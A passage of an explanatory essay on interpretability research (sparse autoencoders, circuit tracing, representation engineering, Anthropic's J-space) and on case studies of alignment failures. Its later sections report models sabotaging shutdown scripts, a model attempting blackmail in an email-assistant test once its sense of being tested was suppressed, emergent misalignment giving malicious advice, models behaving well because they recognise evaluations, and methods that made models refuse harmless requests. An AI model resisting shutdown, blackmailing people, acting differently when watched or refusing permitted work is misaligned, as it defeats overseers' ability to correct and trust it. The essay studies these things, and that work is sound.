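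Suppose only one feature is active, with strength 1. Reading along its own direction gives 1, reading along either neighbouring direction gives cos 72° = 0.31, and reading along either of the other two gives cos 144° = −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and setting negative values to zero, as a relu unit does, leaves only the correct feature. This method fails if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active together. They contribute 0.31 each, so 0.31 remains after the subtraction and the inactive feature wrongly appears active.

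Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about one input in 1,000. If each is active on half of inputs, this happens on 81% of them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the general condition as far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of active features.

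In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to train networks without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but concluded that this would not work for language models. For example, a model might have a single neuron that is either on or off, and have to predict the next word in four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on for just one context, the model gets that word right but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron is on for two contexts, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though there is no superposition.

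### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues instead left the network as it was and trained a second one to untangle its activations. This second network, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>

Each d<sub>i</sub> is a direction of length 1, each f<sub>i</sub> is how active that feature is (never below zero), and b is a constant. Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute each f<sub>i</sub> from x, in order to minimise

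‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>n</sub>)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features, with its size set by λ. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more features than neurons could copy the activations perfectly in countless meaningless ways. In the pentagon, for example, an activation of 1 along one direction equals the sum of the two neighbouring directions, each multiplied by 1.62. Neither version has any reconstruction error, but the penalty is λ for the correct one and 3.24λ for the other.

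Bricken and colleagues used this method on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion sets of activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training text:

- Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active.
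- Forcing the feature to a high value makes the model produce Arabic script, and removing it makes the model worse at predicting such text.
- No neuron does the same job. The closest one responds to a mixture of languages other than English.
- A second model, trained from a different random start, has a matching feature, and the two features' activities have a correlation of 0.91.

The forcing and removal tests are particularly good evidence because the autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on their effect on the output. However, the researchers picked this feature partly because Arabic script is easy to define. They also had no single score for a dictionary's quality, so they relied partly on judging whether its features made sense. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a similar method that another team developed independently.

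In 2024 companies applied autoencoders to their commercial models. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when researchers forced it to a very high value, the model claimed to be the bridge. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. The activations reconstructed from these features lacked something important, though nobody knew what. When OpenAI ran GPT-4 on them instead of the real ones, performance dropped to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

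### Dictionaries against simple probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user is trying to do harm, including those with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). Their baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a number learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and checks whether the total is high enough.

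The researchers expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. They trained the detectors on four jailbreaks and tested them on two others and on prompts from different sources.

Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher over 99.9% of the time, even on the unfamiliar set. The best single feature from the dictionary could not fit even the training examples well. About 20 features together did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the dictionary had discarded some of the relevant information.

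The autoencoder did help expose a flaw in the training data. Its feature for question marks separated the two groups very well because only the harmless training examples contained questions. The team removed such differences before the main comparison. This probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what the autoencoder contributed.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could detect such problems in a dataset about as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough method for comparison. After these and similar findings, the DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders.

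This is strong evidence against using the method to catch known problems, but weaker evidence about whether it can find unknown ones. A probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, and nobody has those for a problem nobody has thought of. An autoencoder doesn't need labels, so people can look through its features for problems they didn't anticipate. But if it discards information about something as obvious as harmful intent, it may also discard information about those problems. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their dictionaries were not good enough or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

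### Attribution graphs

Even a perfect dictionary for one layer would list its features without showing how they connect. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues tried to add the connections. They trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of a model's neurons using sparse features, each of which can contribute to all later layers. Substituting these features for the neurons produces a "replacement model".

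The largest transcoder for an 18-layer language model had ten million features, and the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's 50% of the time. The team had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the match on ordinary text is probably better. But errors build up from layer to layer. If each of the model's 17 layers of neurons independently had a 96% chance of preserving the right prediction, all 17 would preserve it only half the time.

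To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the activity their features don't capture, as unexplained error, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the mechanism is right. They test the mechanism by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions, which mostly agreed.

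Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the attribution graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for producing their first letters, which in turn support "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which their method does not explain.

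A complete graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour, but it often still leaves a reader with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method, reports that about 25% of prompts yield a satisfying insight. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

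### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, returned to the idea of training networks that are easier to understand. They mainly limited the connections, whereas Bricken and colleagues had limited how many neurons could be active. After each training step, the OpenAI team set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks.

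One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (neurons and the channels that layers use to read and write information) and nine connections. One neuron is active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

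Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a bracket signal over all the text so far, and a high average means that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. Two brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, but two in 40 tokens average 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for a single bracket in ten tokens. The model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. This is probably the paper's best result, because understanding a few components led to a correct prediction about networks that nobody had taken apart.

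On average, the circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predict text equally well. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. If that ratio held for large models, a readable equivalent of a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. The team also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and thinks such networks will probably never match the most capable models.

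Even in these models, explaining a circuit took a researcher about a day, and the three circuits the team explained by hand were among the simplest. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. The team tested its circuits by replacing all other activations with their averages, and acknowledged that only some form of causal scrubbing would give full confidence in them.

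### Whether understood parts add up to an understood whole

These results support the premise that people can understand components, at least some of the time. Researchers have explained curve detectors, name movers and the Arabic script feature well enough to predict what happens when someone alters them. There is much less support for the further premise that understanding the components makes the whole network tractable. As the networks got larger, the explanations covered less of what they do. Nanda and colleagues explained a network's answers to all 12,769 of its possible inputs. Wang and colleagues explained most of what the attention heads contribute on one type of sentence, and an attribution graph covers a single prompt.

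Simon's idea of a nearly decomposable system helps to explain why. Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's parts separate, and superposition makes features share neurons. Gao and colleagues in effect forced the parts of their networks to stay mostly separate, like rooms divided by the thick walls in Simon's building. The four main components of the quotation mark circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up study, found that a substantial share of the remaining weights in such networks could be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary networks.

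It is unclear whether better engineering will eliminate the extra computation these networks need. Gao and colleagues see room for much more efficient training, but they also say capable models might do complex things in ways that have no simple description. If so, better tools would find more parts without making the whole model much easier to understand.

The gaps in these explanations matter most to someone trying to rule out a hidden tendency to deceive, because the tendency could be in the neurons that Wang and colleagues left running or in the activity that Ameisen and colleagues had to label as error.

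## The objection that networks are too complex to explain from their parts, 2022 to 2026

Better tools may eventually fill the gaps in these explanations, but some critics think they never will, because a neural network has too many interacting parts. Their reasons don't all lead to the same conclusion. If nobody can predict what a network will do, that counts against understanding it at any level, but if neurons are merely the wrong place to start, an explanation could start somewhere else.

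### Systems that people can only run

A system is computationally irreducible if people can learn its future state only by letting it run, with no shortcut like the calculations astronomers use to predict where the Earth will be. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from 2022, argues that ecosystems are computationally irreducible and that an advanced AI system acting in the world probably will be too. If so, studying the AI system's internals would not provide a shortcut, and the most efficient way to find out what it will do is to run it in the exact environment where it will work.

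The essay uses the Human Brain Project as a warning. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted this $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain. The critics quoted in the essay thought it was much too early to build a simulation up from single neurons, and objected that the project had sidelined people who study thought and behaviour. They did not say that brains were unpredictable in principle. AI developers also start from a much better position than the project did, because they already have an exact working copy of the network.

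Irreducibility matters more for long chains of actions. A language model takes a fixed number of steps to produce one token, but an agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions. If each prediction has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance of correctly predicting 1,000 actions in a row is about 0.004%.

Safety rarely requires such exact predictions, though. Suppose a program prints a sequence of numbers, and nobody can find the thousandth without computing all the earlier ones. Anyone who reads the program can still see that it has no instruction to delete files. A commenter on the 2022 essay made a similar point about AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. People can't predict its moves without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win. The essay's author agreed that the problem was with detailed predictions, but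 was still somewhat pessimistic about coarser ones.

The essay gives an example of a coarse prediction that works. Most sexually reproducing species have about equal numbers of male and female offspring, and the biologist Ronald Fisher's explanation requires no knowledge of any particular animal. If there were one male for every three females, the average male would have three times as many offspring as the average female. Parents with more sons would have more grandchildren, and males would become more common until the numbers evened out. According to the essay, such precise predictions are rare and cover only a small part of what an animal does.

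Irreducibility therefore limits any explanation of a network, whether it starts from neurons or from larger patterns. It rules out predicting everything an agent will do, but researchers could still establish general properties and explain failures afterwards.

### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers that researchers should assume mechanistic interpretability will not succeed. One reason they give is that an explanation has to be short enough for a person to understand, while the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. A kilobyte, about a paragraph of text, is a billion times smaller than a terabyte. If that much compression were possible, they argue, developers could probably make the model far smaller.

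The network that adds modulo 113 fits this argument well. It has over 200,000 weights, but Nanda and colleagues' explanation takes about a page and covers every possible input. A one-line program can do the same addition, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. Nobody has replaced a leading language model with a page of code, so a page is probably too short to explain one.

An explanation can be useful without being short. Readers of an encyclopaedia look up the article they need and don't have to learn the rest. An account of a network could work in the same way, with millions of entries and a good index. This would suit someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer. It would suit a safety inspector less well, because they would have to check every entry to make sure that none describes something that could cause a disaster. AI systems might do the checking, but then people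 would have to trust those systems.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's more serious point is that compression loses rare cases, and the risks are often in those cases. Suppose a short explanation correctly predicts a model's behaviour on 99.99% of inputs. If the model answers a billion queries a day, the explanation is wrong about 100,000 of them each day, and any attempts at deception could be among them.

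They also describe explanations that failed on examples other than those they were based on. In 2021, researchers reported that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to share a clear pattern, but the pattern did not hold on a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of its language model Chinchilla that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

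This argument is awkward for Hendrycks and Hiscott, however, because the higher-level descriptions they want researchers to use instead are usually shorter than a description of a circuit, and so leave out even more. The argument counts against any brief account that claims to be complete, so it does the most damage to the hope that understanding could rule out rare failures.

### Regularities above the parts

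Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to emergence, in which a large system has properties that a few of its components alone would not have. Their main evidence is that removing whole layers from a model often changes its behavior little. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, had called such results incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

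That conclusion is too strong. An airliner can fly with one engine off, but its engines still explain how it flies. Wang and colleagues even explain self-repair in GPT-2, a form of robustness, in terms of the model's components.

A claim of emergence is more convincing when large-scale quantities can be predicted from one another alone. For example, two containers of gas with the same volume, temperature and number of molecules have almost exactly the same pressure, however the individual molecules are moving. Researchers can test a coarse description of a network in a similar way, by changing a large-scale pattern in its activations, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the behaviour changes as the description predicts.

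Even a good coarse description of a network may be unsafe to rely on alone. One wrong character in a program can let an attacker in, and no average over the code would reveal it. Similarly, a small group of weights could make a network misbehave on one rare input while hardly affecting its usual activity.

Emergence is an argument only against starting from the smallest parts. If the useful regularities are among larger patterns, researchers need to understand those patterns, just as physicists explain superconductivity in terms of pairs of electrons.

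### Concepts that people might not recognise

Anyone who looks for an honesty feature assumes that the network has one. There is good evidence that networks represent many recognisable things, such as Arabic script, as directions in their activations. It is a much bigger claim that they represent everything this way, and that every direction has a meaning people can name. If both claims were true, developers could list all of a model's features and check whether any were dangerous.

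A longer list of features can be a worse explanation. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using ten directions for colours and ten for shapes. A learned dictionary with 100 entries could have one for every combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square". Each entry would make sense by itself, but the list would not show that the network represents colour and shape separately.

Some directions may also mean nothing outside the calculation that uses them. Many computer programs, for example, keep a counter of how often they have repeated a step. The counter matches nothing in the program's input or output, so someone who knew only when it was high or low would struggle to say what it was for.

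A system can even act on reasons that it does not store anywhere. AlphaZero chooses one move over another because a search through many possible continuations gave that move a higher score. The program stores the score, but the reasons for it are spread across the whole search. A bacterium acts as if its goal were to have many descendants, though nothing inside it represents that goal. A model could in principle deceive people through a combination of many habits, without any single feature for deception.

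This objection is a strong reason not to trust a catalogue of features, whether they are large patterns or small ones, but it is weaker against explaining how the network computes. Someone who understood AlphaZero's search would know why it prefers some moves, even though no part of the program represents the reason.

### Finding a direction from contrasting prompts

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the field into reading, which locates a concept in the activations, and control, which uses the result to steer the model.

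To read a concept such as truthfulness, Zou and colleagues do the following:

1. They insert statements that vary in truthfulness into a template ending "The amount of truthfulness is", and record the activations at the last token.
2. They pair up the statements and subtract one set of activations from the other.
3. They find the direction v along which these differences vary most.

Five to 128 examples are usually enough. For a behaviour such as lying, the researchers use pairs of prompts in which only one prompt requires the behaviour. They can then use the vector v like a linear probe, since the weighted sum R·v measures how strongly any activations R express the concept.

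Here is how reading and steering would work in a network with two activations, where R is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8).

| Operation | Formula | Activations | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave unchanged | R | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Strengthen the concept | R + v | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 |
| Weaken it | R − v | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 |
| Remove it | R − (R·v)v | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Zou and colleagues compared three ways of choosing answers on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test whose questions invite common misconceptions. The standard method picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as text. The second asks the model how truthful each option is, and the third reads truthfulness from the model's activations, using a direction found from examples. They tried three sets of examples, so the last column gives a range.

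| Llama 2 chat model | Standard method | Asking the model | Reading activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

Zou and colleagues concluded that the models often knew the right answer and were dishonest when they gave a wrong one. A simpler explanation is that misconceptions appear often in text, so the standard method favours them. Asking the largest model raised its score by 29 points, and looking inside it added only another 7 to 11, though looking inside helped the smallest model much more.

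A reading can also pick up information that the model does not use, so steering is a better check. Zou and colleagues report that steering a model towards honesty raised its score on the same test by 18.1 points. They did this without explaining any neuron or circuit, so this is good evidence that a coarse description can be enough to change behaviour.

Representation engineering is closer to mechanistic interpretability than its supporters suggest, since both study directions in a network's activations. Olah and colleagues found directions and then tried to work out what they meant, while Zou and colleagues chose concepts and looked for directions that matched. Choosing the concept first makes the search much easier, but, as with a probe, it can miss concepts that researchers didn't think to look for.

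### The J-space

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published a way to find large-scale patterns without choosing the concepts in advance. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each position in a text, a language model keeps a running list of activations that every layer reads and adds to. The researchers calculated how a small change to this list at one layer would affect the list at the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 passages of text:

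J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final</sub>/∂h<sub>ℓ</sub>

Here h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the list of activations at layer ℓ, and J<sub>ℓ</sub> is a table of how much each of them affects each activation at the end. Multiplying h<sub>ℓ</sub> by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and then applying the model's usual final step produces a ranked list of tokens. Because of the averaging, the list shows words the activations make the model more likely to use at some point, not just the next word.

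The method assigns a direction to every token in the model's vocabulary. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. The J-space is the set of activation patterns you can get by adding a small number of these directions together. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without writing the word. The researchers found "spider" in the J-space partway through the calculation. When they swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

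In another experiment, the researchers found the pattern for the hidden step without using the J-space, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same step. They then split this pattern into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10–15% of the pattern's variation but had most of the effect on the answer. Swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the J-space from changing.

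The J-space does much less well on the test that works for a gas. If it were enough to predict behaviour, replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent together. That swap did, but swaps of this kind worked in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or in 101 at double strength. They failed most often where the original concept was weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle those concepts outside the J-space, or the method may be using the wrong directions for them.

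Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that removing the J-space's most active contents reduced multi-step reasoning to near zero, while the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. In another test, the model read a Spanish passage and was asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. It named Gabriel García Márquez. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

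The J-space can reveal what behavioural tests miss. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space. When the researchers removed the directions for words like these, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. So its perfect record depended partly on signs that the situation was a test.

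Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to make a model safe. A well-practised bad habit might bypass the J-space, as writing Spanish does. The method can name only single-token concepts, and it does not show how they relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present, a reader has to guess that the eight refers to the legs.

Researchers found the J-space without first explaining any neuron, which supports the case for starting from larger patterns. The J-space then made it easier to tell which smaller parts were worth studying. The researchers identified the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that best copy J-space contents from one position to another. When they inserted a concept into the model's activations, the model could normally report it 54% of the time. Removing these heads reduced the rate to 9%, while removing randomly chosen heads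 did not reduce it.

### Access, recurring structure and Potts's replies

The comparison between networks and the weather leaves out researchers' complete access to a network's activations. *The limited upside of interpretability* replies that this access would speed up the work only moderately, because it does not remove irreducibility and was not enough to explain the microprocessor. But the J-space experiments required such access, because the researchers had to compute exact derivatives and change two directions without changing the rest.

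Networks would also be easier to explain if similar structures recurred across them, because researchers could reuse much of what they learned from one network on the next. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their main results in three Claude models, and found the J-space in a model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. All of these models came from one company, so they are weak evidence about networks in general. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several close similarities between Claude and the brain system that, in their theory, makes information available for conscious report. Their commentary was not fully independent, because they discussed the results with Anthropic while the study was still changing.

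Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, replied to several kinds of sceptic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, published in August 2025. Some sceptics think the best models are bound to be impossible to interpret, and he answered that biologists study harder systems and are not discouraged. This is a good reason to try, but not evidence that researchers will succeed.

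Potts had a better answer to the complaint that interpretability never improves models. Researchers studying the components of transformers had discovered induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. He said this discovery helped others design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. This is a real but modest example of how explaining a network's components can lead to more capable models.

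Some of his other examples rely on a very broad definition of interpretability. He included research on how transformers represent word order, which helped make long inputs possible. He used it to argue against the view that Sutton's bitter lesson makes interpretability pointless, since the improvement came from analysing a limitation, without building human knowledge into the model. By that definition, Santurkar's experiments on batch normalisation would also be interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to something narrower, the attempt to explain a network through its neurons and circuits.

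Potts conceded the most on safety, where he could not name a success for interpretability. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour. OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions, and as far as the public knows, nobody used an explanation of its internals. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expected such tests to start failing as the stakes rose.

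## Alignment failures investigated with and without looking inside, 2025 to 2026

Developers and researchers described several failures from 2025 and 2026 in some detail, including the sycophantic GPT-4o. Their accounts usually cover how people noticed, explained and responded to the problem, so readers can judge how much looking inside the model helped and whether a simpler method would have been enough.

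### Gemini and the shutdown warning

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script so they could finish, which looked like a drive to survive.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it describes in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. The team didn't examine any activations. It read the reasoning that Gemini wrote before acting, and found that Gemini kept looking for a way to finish the maths or at least save its progress. Gemini also often wondered whether getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. The team concluded that the model had two conflicting instructions and could not tell which came first. It tested this by changing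 the setup, with 1,000 runs of each version:

| Setup | Gemini complied |
| --- | --- |
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown message may come and that Gemini must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but Gemini will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the maths is finished | 100% |

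The 7% makes the original behaviour look worse than it was, because the team counted anything except immediate compliance, even a quick look at a file, as a failure. Even with a perfect score over 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Still, a strong survival drive should have shown up in the fourth row, but it did not. The same clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

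Palisade also tried clearer instructions, and some resistance remained. DeepMind's team found that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. It reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A simple conflict between instructions does not explain this difference.

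One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the explanation wasn't reassuring. An AI system can't finish any task if it is shut down, so a capable system will tend to resist shutdown even without any special wish to survive. A clearer prompt prevents one instance of this but doesn't remove the tendency. The reply was that a goal people can override with a sentence is much less dangerous than one that persists across every conversation. Both points seem right. The experiment explains what happened in this environment, but it provides little evidence about a future model that follows instructions less faithfully.

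### Emergent misalignment

In another case, researchers found the problem from a model's behaviour but learned more about it by looking inside. Researchers had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

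To find out why, they compared the model before and after the bad training:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen a lot on 44 test questions.
2. They steered the original model with each of these features to see which ones produced malicious answers, and steered the misaligned models the opposite way to see whether the answers improved.
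3. They read the texts that most strongly activated the ten most effective features.

The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm. The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Making the model more like a malicious character made it more likely to write insecure code, which lowered the loss, but such a character also does many other bad things. The code examples fitted both "write insecure code" and "be this sort of character", much as four inputs fitted both exclusive-or networks.

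Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suspect that training drew on something the model already represented.

The fix was further training, which did not use the model's internals. After 35 training steps, each on four examples of secure code, misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Part of the explanation was also available without internal access, because o3-mini sometimes wrote in its reasoning about taking on a "bad boy" persona. GPT-4o does not write out reasoning like this, so the internal features were more useful for that model.

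Internal features were most useful as an early warning of misalignment. When researchers mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, while the behavioural test still showed no misalignment. In the mixtures they tried, misaligned answers first appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive on other tests.

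Using this warning requires knowing which feature to watch, and the team had chosen it by studying models that were already misaligned. They also tried a version of the first step that used only activity on the training data, without the test questions. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, few enough for a person to read through, but it is unknown whether that person would have picked out the right ones. The team describes its case as fairly easy because the bad behaviour was obvious and came from brief, narrow training.

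The team also said that the autoencoder led them to useful hypotheses faster than simpler ways of finding directions did. This is consistent with DeepMind's earlier result, in which autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting a known problem, because with emergent misalignment nobody knew in advance which concept to look for.

### Ten failures that already had tests

Researchers can sometimes mitigate a failure without explaining it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to fix ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to two days proposing training methods, testing each for about half an hour on one GPU, and reading one another's results.

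The agents' score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 50%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests using the geometric mean, which a very low score on any one test pulls down sharply. A method that scored 64%, 64% and 1% would have an ordinary average of 43% but a geometric mean of 16%.

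The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favors the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

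Very little of this required knowing how the models worked. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56% mainly trained the model on examples of good answers, and 28% trained it to prefer better answers to worse ones. About a quarter added some form of activation steering, and methods against jailbreaks also edited a direction linked to refusing requests. Those methods depend on white-box research, but they need only the finding that a certain direction affects a certain behaviour, not an explanation of how the model decides to refuse.

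In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

All of this depends on good tests. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others. In a separate run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method scored more than twice as high as the best acceptable one, partly by making the model refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had anticipated this problem and rejected the method. The main experiments did not check for refusals of harmless requests, and the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, though each drop was within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues also point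 out that if nobody has thought to test for a failure, the agents would have nothing to optimise.

### A model that recognised its tests

Even a good test can stop working if the model detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the 2025 safety report released with the model, describes 100 made-up scenarios that gave the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but over 80% of the time its output also included a comment that the situation looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

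Anyone reading the answers could tell that the model recognised the tests, but not how it would have behaved if it hadn't. To estimate that, Anthropic's researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to tests or fiction and steered the model away from each in turn. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, such as one for "fake or suspicious content", and four came from contrasting pairs of prompts.

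| Direction suppressed | Remarks about being tested | Misaligned actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Over 80% | 0% |
| Each of the 14 chosen directions | Fewer | 0% to 5% for most, 8–9% at most |
| Each of ten random features | Slightly fewer | 0% |

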